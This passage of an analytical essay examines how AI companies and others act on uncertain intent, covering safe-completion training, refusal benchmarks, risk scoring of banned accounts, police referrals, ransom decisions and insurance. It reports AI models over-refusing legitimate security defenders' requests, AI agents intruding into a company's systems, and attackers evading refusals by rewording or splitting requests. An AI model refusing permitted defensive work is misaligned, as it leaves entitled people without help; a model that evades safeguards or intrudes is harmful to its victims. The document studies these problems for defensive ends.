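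Lee also recommends planting fake credentials and fake systems, because AI agents can't easily tell them from real ones. An honest employee has little reason to try a fake password, so its use is good evidence that something is wrong. The motive is still unclear, since the person using it could be a colleague testing the company's security.

### Answers shaped by likely harm

AI companies can apply the same idea to what a model writes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed the safety training of its models for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to judge a request and then either answer or refuse it. The researchers gave one of these models, o3, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. It answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded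 more suspicious.

The new method judges the answer instead. During training, one program scores how helpful an answer is (h) and another scores how well it follows the safety rules (s), both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is:

r = h × s

The invented scores below show the effect for the request about pyrotechnics.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
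| Relevant safety standards, and what to ask the manufacturer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The second answer is better, and choosing it doesn't require deciding whether the user is planning a firework display or an attack. The answer GPT-5 actually gave was similar. The model withheld the specifications, pointed to safety standards and offered to help draft questions for suppliers.

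OpenAI compared a refusal-trained model with one that differed only in its newer safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The model with the newer training gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and was about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other model refused. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, people rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found its answers more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

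The researchers also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 on 620 prompts related to dangerous biology. Among unsafe answers, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's and 42.7% of o3's could cause moderate or high harm. This is weaker evidence for the training method because the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI was also testing its own products, although the human raters used their own judgement and did not see the company's safety rules.

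The method takes some account of intent. If a user says that he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give him even general information that it would give to someone else. A malicious user can avoid this refusal by not mentioning his plan.

Later tests by others were less encouraging. *OpenSafeIntent* sorted 20 models' answers to ambiguous requests by type and judged 58% of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct ones. The safest type, at 19% unsafe, replaced the request with a safer task and helped with that in detail. For example, if someone asks how to get into an account without the password, a high-level answer might list the usual weaknesses in login systems, while a reframed one would explain how to recover one's own account. Models may have given high-level answers to the riskiest requests, so the figures don't prove that vagueness made the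 answers worse, but they suggest that leaving out the steps is not enough to make an answer safe.

The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers worded each ambiguous request in five ways, all five answers were safe in only 53% of cases and mixed in another 25%, so a determined user could rephrase the request. GPT-5.4 had the highest score for being both safe and helpful, 0.56 out of 1, but it had also written the test's prompts. When it gave an unsafe answer to an ambiguous request and was shown the request again, it often correctly classified it as one that called for limited help.

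*DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that take images as well as text. OpenAI's GPT-5 models were the best at giving safe but useful answers, yet averaged only 7.9%. The task differed from OpenAI's own test, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose a similar approach for requests about hacking. They found that three leading models refused a request with one introduction and carried it out with another, although the requested actions were identical. In their framework, a company ignores the stated purpose and rates a request in five ways:

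- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would require
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

Checking a program for security flaws contributes little to an attack. Writing code to exploit the flaws contributes more, and finding targets and running the code against them is most of an attack. The framework doesn't set a cutoff, because companies accept different levels of risk.

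The last rating still depends partly on intent. Linder and colleagues treat a request that legitimate users rarely make as more likely to be malicious, which is a judgement about what people who make that request usually intend. They also admit that an attacker can defeat the framework by splitting an attack into harmless-looking requests, as GTG-1002 did, so companies would still have to examine a user's requests together.

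### Scoring risk when intent is unclear

Anthropic's risk score for banned accounts does look across requests, and it still works when nobody knows what the user wanted. The company calls it ARiES, short for AI Risk Enablement Score. In their study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues add three parts to get a total out of 100:

- threat, up to 35 points, for clear malicious intent, technical skill, attempts to avoid detection, and links to known threats
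- vulnerability, up to 35 points, for how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the way of using it was
- impact, up to 30 points, for actual or potential consequences

If a beginner accidentally makes a working exploit that can spread by itself, an analyst might give 0 points for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 18 for potential impact. These invented scores add up to 48, slightly above the 46.8 average for the banned accounts, but the traditional formula would multiply them and give 0.

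Intent still affects the total. If a skilled attacker with an openly malicious aim had made the same exploit and scored 30 points for threat, the total would be 78.

The strongest marker of a high score was using Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4 points, which may partly reflect the scoring method, since Guru and colleagues say that it gives such techniques a high weight. The share of accounts rated at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

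ARiES doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed or how likely a user is to be hostile, so a score of 48 can't be compared with the 2% threshold for replacing credentials. Because the study included only accounts that Anthropic had already banned, it doesn't measure how many honest users would also score 48. A high score is therefore a good reason to review what the model did for the beginner, but not enough to justify treating the beginner as a criminal.

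### Defenders who get blocked

Hugging Face's responders ran into the main drawback of ignoring intent while investigating what the agents had done. They wanted AI models to analyse the attack log, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and exploits. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' filters blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face, the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

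The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that the switch delayed the response, and that each refusal forces an analyst back to manual work while the attacker has no such problem. The attacker didn't have that problem here, because OpenAI had weakened the attacking models' refusals for its test. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the delay was, and it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

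Hugging Face didn't name the models that blocked it, but Anthropic, at least, had made its filters this strict on purpose. The Stack quotes the company's announcement of 30 June, about two weeks before the intrusion, that it had set the filters on its newest models to catch some requests it knew were probably harmless. A request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. In terms of the threshold rule, Anthropic had decided that L was very large compared with C. But C is much higher for a company under attack than for a student with homework, and a filter that checks only the text applies the same threshold to both.

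Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse defenders' requests. They used 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

The refusals were concentrated where defenders needed help most. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of others. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled attacks in meaning as well as vocabulary. A program given only whether a prompt contained such words or a claim of authorisation could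 barely predict refusals, but one given a representation of the prompt's full meaning did much better.

The refusal rate was higher when students mentioned that they were on the defending team or had permission (21.8%) than when they did not (11.6%). When the explanations were removed from those same prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%.

There may be some logic in this. The overall rates imply that only about 6% of the conversations contained a claim of permission, and GTG-1002 and the attacker in Mexico both made claims of this kind. If attackers made them 30% of the time, to take an invented figure, such a claim would multiply the odds that a request was hostile by five. But if only one request in 10,000 was hostile, the claim would raise the chance to about one in 2,000, which is little reason to refuse an honest student.

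The study has limits. The three models date from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague, generic advice as refusal. Newer models may do better, although the experience of Hugging Face's responders suggests the problem persisted in July 2026.

There is much less evidence about wrongful bans. Campbell and colleagues studied only refusals, and Guru and colleagues didn't estimate how many of the 832 bans were mistakes. A wrongful ban probably does more harm to a security researcher than a refusal, because it can end a project. Suppose a refusal costs an honest researcher $20 and a ban $2,000, and either would prevent a $98,000 loss if the user were hostile. A refusal is then justified when the chance that the user is hostile is above about 0.02%, and a ban when it is above 2%. A company that bans people on evidence that justifies only a refusal is acting too early, even if its filter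 is working as intended.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Campbell and colleagues want models to get better at inferring intent, partly by considering more of the conversation. Linder and colleagues think a model can't reliably infer intent from a request, so it should weigh the likely harm against the benefit to defenders. Their approach might have helped Hugging Face, since explaining an attack that has already happened does little to help someone carry out a new one. But an attacker could submit a log of a failed attack and ask what went wrong.

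### Checking who is asking

If the text of a request doesn't show whether the user is a defender or an attacker, an AI company can ask for information about the user, as Anthropic has done for hacking. According to Guru and colleagues, its most capable models block activities such as developing ransomware, but defenders can still use them for riskier dual-use work through the company's Cyber Verification Program.

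The company then has to judge who someone is instead of what they want. Even an imperfect identity check can help. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $100 and a harmful answer costs $199,900, so the model should refuse a request when more than 0.05% of the users sending it are hostile. If one in 1,000 unverified users is hostile but only one in 100,000 verified users is, the model should refuse the unverified users and answer the verified ones.

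Identity is easier to check than purpose, but confirming who someone is does not show that they have permission. CTech points out that the difference between defence and attack often depends on who gives a command, which system they control and what authority they have. A security tester with a genuine employer and a clean record could still attack a company that never hired him. The bug-bounty receipts of the attacker linked to ShinyHunters, if they existed, might have impressed the person reviewing the application. In the biology cases, knowing where a scientist worked did not establish the purpose of the research.

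Someone who steals a verified user's API key may also gain the trust given to that user. Anthropic could limit the damage by watching for sudden changes in how the account is used, but that would again mean judging conduct.

Verification also takes time, which a company under attack may not have. Lee advises testing a capable open-weight model before an emergency, because "an exception process is not a fallback". That would have spared Hugging Face some trouble, but it is harder for a small company without the hardware or staff. Attackers can also download the same model.

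Other people may fail the check for reasons unrelated to what they would do. A student in the defence competition might have no employer to vouch for her. In June 2026, a US export control directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as SANS recounts. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to partners it had vetted, so a foreign defender could pass the vetting and still lose access. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic released both models again on 30 June with the stricter filters that also catch harmless requests.

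## Decisions that turn on motive

A company can replace a stolen password without knowing what the thief wanted, because the step takes little effort and works against any thief. Whether to pay a ransom does depend on motive, since paying may recover the data if the attacker wants money but is a waste if the attacker wants the data destroyed.

### Paying a ransom

Suppose an attacker has encrypted data worth $3 million to a company and demands $1 million. Leave aside the laws that restrict ransom payments. If the attacker wants money, the company thinks paying has an 80% chance of getting the data back. If the attacker wants destruction, it has none. When q is the probability that the motive is extortion, the average gain from paying, in millions of dollars, is:

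q × 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 2.4q − 1

Paying is worthwhile when q is above 1 ÷ 2.4, or about 42%. At 50%, the company gains $0.2 million on average by paying.

Suppose the company could learn the motive for certain before it decided. Half the time it would find an extortionist, pay, and gain $1.4 million on average, and the other half it would keep its money. That averages $0.7 million, so knowing the motive is worth $0.5 million. If the shutdown costs $100,000 a day, an investigation is worth at most five days of shutdown, and fewer if the investigators are unlikely to reach a certain answer. The information is worth much less to a company that is already fairly sure. If it already put the chance of extortion at 90%, certainty would add only $0.1 million.

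Victims can also ask the attacker to decrypt a sample file. If nine in ten extortionists would manage this and only one in ten wreckers would, a successful test raises the chance of extortion from 50% to 90%, and a failed one lowers it to 10%. The test is then worth about $0.38 million, most of what knowing the motive for certain would be worth, and it may take only a few hours. But a successful test can mislead, as when the people holding NotPetya's key decrypted a file for Motherboard even though paying could not have repaired the locked disks.

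The company doesn't need to know the attacker's whole motive to make this decision. An activist who would sell the key counts as an extortionist here, whatever else the activist wants.

### When to remove an intruder

Responders often find an intruder on a few machines and suspect that others are compromised too. If they clean only those few, a spy may notice, go quiet on the others and install new ways back in. In 2020, cybersecurity agencies from five countries, including the United States and Britain, warned in joint guidance that acting too early can tip off an intruder, who may then hide or do more damage. Against a spy, it may be better to watch for two weeks, find every foothold and close them all in one night, but a saboteur might use those two weeks to wreck the network.

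Suppose an intruder is either a spy or planning to do damage. If the intruder is a spy, cleaning up immediately costs $1.8 million more than waiting, because the spy keeps access for months longer. If the intruder plans to do damage, waiting costs $5 million more on average. The threshold rule then favours cleaning up immediately when the chance of planned damage is above about 26%.

In the earlier stolen-credentials example, the analyst put extortion, espionage and testing at 29% each and preparation for sabotage at 12%. An extortionist about to encrypt everything is as urgent as a saboteur, so the chance of planned damage is about 41%. If a tester costs the company nothing whether it waits or acts, waiting loses about $2.1 million on average and acting at once about $0.5 million. The company should act at once, even though it can't say which of three motives is the most likely.

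Some saboteurs leave defenders more time to respond. If US agencies are right that Volt Typhoon was keeping its access for a future conflict, a water company that found the group when tensions were low could probably spend two weeks looking for every foothold. During a crisis over Taiwan, waiting that long would be reckless. In either case, the company could first disconnect its pumps from the office network, though the intruder might notice.

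### Warning the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Five of the victims were students at the local secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without referring her to the police.

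Software that scans for misuse, including possible support for violence, had flagged the account. Staff then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes that threshold as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

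Outsiders know much less about what she wrote. Owen and Hayes (2026) report in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a McGill University policy brief, that the software flagged her conversations several times and that employees debated a referral before the company's leaders decided against it. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that the conversations concerned gun violence and that safety staff recommended contacting the police.

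No court has tested those claims (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*), and the province plans to amend its complaint once it has the chat logs. OpenAI is also fighting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*). Until the logs are released, nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI misapplied its threshold or correctly applied a bad one.

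The threshold required judging both whether a user was serious and when the user would act. Someone eight months away from an attack could be entirely serious and still not meet the "imminent" requirement. That may not describe the shooter in June 2025, since she may not have had a plan by then.

The ban required only a breach of the rules, so OpenAI could impose it without determining what she intended. But it didn't keep her off ChatGPT; after her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. A ban also gives nobody outside the company a reason to check on the person or any guns in the house.

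OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the June 2025 account, though hindsight makes that easier to say. She also wrote that experts had worked on the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI was already revising them before the attack. The minister, Evan Solomon, later said that the company would re-examine old cases under the new standard, but OpenAI did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

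OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to charges. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation in the first half of 2026, or roughly 63,000 a quarter. These figures don't show which danger is more common. A reviewer can report abuse images without predicting what the user will do next, because the images are illegal in themselves. With a violent conversation, the reviewer has to judge whether the user is planning violence, writing fiction or venting.

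Geist opposes lower thresholds. He argues that they would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and could expose people to police investigations "or worse" over private writing. He also argues that the same logic would extend to email and text messages. He would require companies to publish their standards and yearly totals of what they disclose.

Suppose a company flags 10,000 people for violent messages, and ten of them will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company refers 50 people to the police, including five of the ten. Under a looser rule, it refers 1,000, including eight of the ten. The looser rule gives the police a chance to stop three more attackers, but the company also reports 947 more people who would have hurt nobody.

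Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do with a report. Many people would accept 947 awkward visits from an officer to prevent three attacks, but not 947 arrests. Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days, accusing him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI offered the case as evidence that referrals work. The farmer denies guilt, and Rijo reports that his lawyer complained that OpenAI passed on only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

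That is a serious gap if true, because a message such as "then he loads the gun" means something else if the model has just asked how the story continues. Diniz (2026) reports in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* that experts stressed the need to examine the full conversation. A referral can reasonably rest on much weaker evidence than an arrest, provided the police receive the context and treat the referral as a reason to make inquiries.

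Lawmakers could push companies to report more. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot services to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions* objects that the duties are unclear and the penalties run to 3% of global revenue. Bank staff who face prosecution for failing to report already file reports to protect themselves, and AI companies might do the same.

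British Columbia's lawsuit would instead create a duty through the courts. It relies on Tarasoff, a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist whose patient had talked of killing a woman and later killed her. No court has applied that duty to an AI company. The comparison is imperfect because a therapist has met the patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI's reviewers were reading what a stranger had typed.

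OpenAI has also announced measures that don't require judging a user's intent. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and will give teenagers less practical information about weapons even when they show no sign of violent intent. These measures may make an attack harder to plan, but they give no warning of one.

### Criminal charges

A 42% chance of extortion can justify paying a ransom, but prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, often including intent. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, knowingly gaining unauthorised access to a computer carries up to two years in prison. An intruder who meant to use that access for a further serious offence, such as fraud, faces up to five years even if they never got that far, though the login records could be the same in both cases.

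Courts usually disregard motive when they decide guilt, but the definitions of some offences include part of it. In the United States, stealing a trade secret for commercial gain carries up to ten years in prison, or up to 15 if the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. An engineer who copies drone designs for a rival firm might leave the same download logs as one who copies them for a foreign government, so prosecutors would need messages, payments or a witness to show whom the theft was meant to benefit.

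The statistics that help a company facing a ransom demand are of little use here. A jury can't convict a particular intruder of attempted extortion just because 60% of intruders are extortionists.

Prosecutors can sometimes choose a charge that requires less proof of intent. An appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction for his 1988 worm, ruling that the government had to prove he meant to access computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to cause damage. Prosecutors might still be unable to meet that lower requirement in the Hugging Face case, because there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

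### Insurance after NotPetya

In a civil case, a party generally has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not, and an insurer that relies on an exclusion normally has to prove that the exclusion applies. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion in losses from NotPetya. Its property policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Merck's insurers blamed Russia and argued that "hostile" covered any act that reflected a wish to do harm.

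On that reading, intent and attribution would have decided the claim. Merck could have recovered its losses if criminals had bungled an extortion attempt, but not if the Russian military had disguised an operation as one. In May 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck. It held that the exclusion required military action and didn't cover a cyberattack on a non-military company, whether a government or a private actor was behind it. So the judges didn't have to decide what the attackers wanted. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

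The food company Mondelez sued its insurer, Zurich, for refusing a claim of more than $100 million. They settled in 2022, so the dispute produced no ruling on the exclusion.

In August 2022, Lloyd's of London told its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies starting in March 2023. These exclusions depend mainly on who backed an attack and how badly it disrupted a country. An insurer can apply them without proving hostility, but it still has to prove state backing, which can take months.

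Terrorism cover depends more directly on motive. The US government's programme for sharing insurers' terrorism losses covers only acts that are part of an effort to coerce the public or the government. If saboteurs blacked out a city and never explained why, insurers and the government might have to argue about the saboteurs' motive.

### Retaliation by states

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into US military computers. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. Within weeks, investigators found that the intruders were two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli who helped them. If the United States had retaliated against Iraq's networks, it would have attacked a country that had no part in the break-ins, and Iraq might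 have mistaken the attack for the start of the air strikes.

A government can also correctly identify the country behind an intrusion but misread its purpose. If US officials mistook ordinary Chinese spying for preparation for war, they might place malware in Chinese utilities as a deterrent. Chinese officials who found it could then conclude that the United States was preparing for war. If US officials instead mistook preparation for war for ordinary spying, they might leave the US water supply exposed.

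Intent can affect the legal case for force too. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected the US claim that its attacks on Iranian oil platforms were self-defence. Among other things, the judges found no proof that the mine that hit an American-flagged tanker was laid specifically to harm that tanker or other American ships. Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling makes intent a requirement for self-defence. If it does, a case like NotPetya would be difficult, because the attackers apparently aimed at Ukraine but also hit companies elsewhere, such as Merck.

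The use of force requires the strongest evidence, because a government can't undo it and the other side may respond before anyone discovers a mistake. Economic sanctions require good evidence of who was responsible, but a government can lift them. Publishing an intruder's methods so that others can defend themselves doesn't require a finding about motive.

### Whether the decision can wait

Prosecutors deciding on criminal charges can usually wait for better evidence of motive instead of guessing. The NotPetya indictment took years, and rushing it would probably not have put any of the Russian officers in custody. Waiting is riskier when a suspect might flee or a provider is about to delete its records, but the authorities can often preserve records before they settle on a charge.

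Insurers can also wait to decide a claim, but the delay can harm the policyholder. Merck's dispute lasted more than six years after the attack. A small company might go bankrupt in that time, which is a reason to pay part of a claim early and dispute the rest later.

Governments can usually delay retaliation, and the 1998 case is a good reason to do so. During an attack, they can disconnect networks and block traffic while they work out who is responsible. The pressure to respond sooner is greatest in a military crisis, when a mistake would also be most dangerous. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion five days before OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. If agents had broken into a power company during a standoff between two armed states, either government might have retaliated before five days had passed.

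Delaying a ransom decision makes sense only while the benefit of further investigation outweighs the harm from waiting, and attackers set deadlines to shorten that time. Decisions about whether to remove a possible saboteur or warn the police about a possible killer are the most urgent, because conclusive evidence of intent may not appear until the attack happens.

Even then, a decision not to act needn't be final. Responders who choose to watch an intruder can agree in advance to cut off access if the intruder touches the backups or control systems. An AI company that decides against calling the police can set a date to review the case, and reopen it if the person returns under another account or the company changes its criteria. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, more than seven months before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, and there is no public sign that it reviewed the account again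 in that time.
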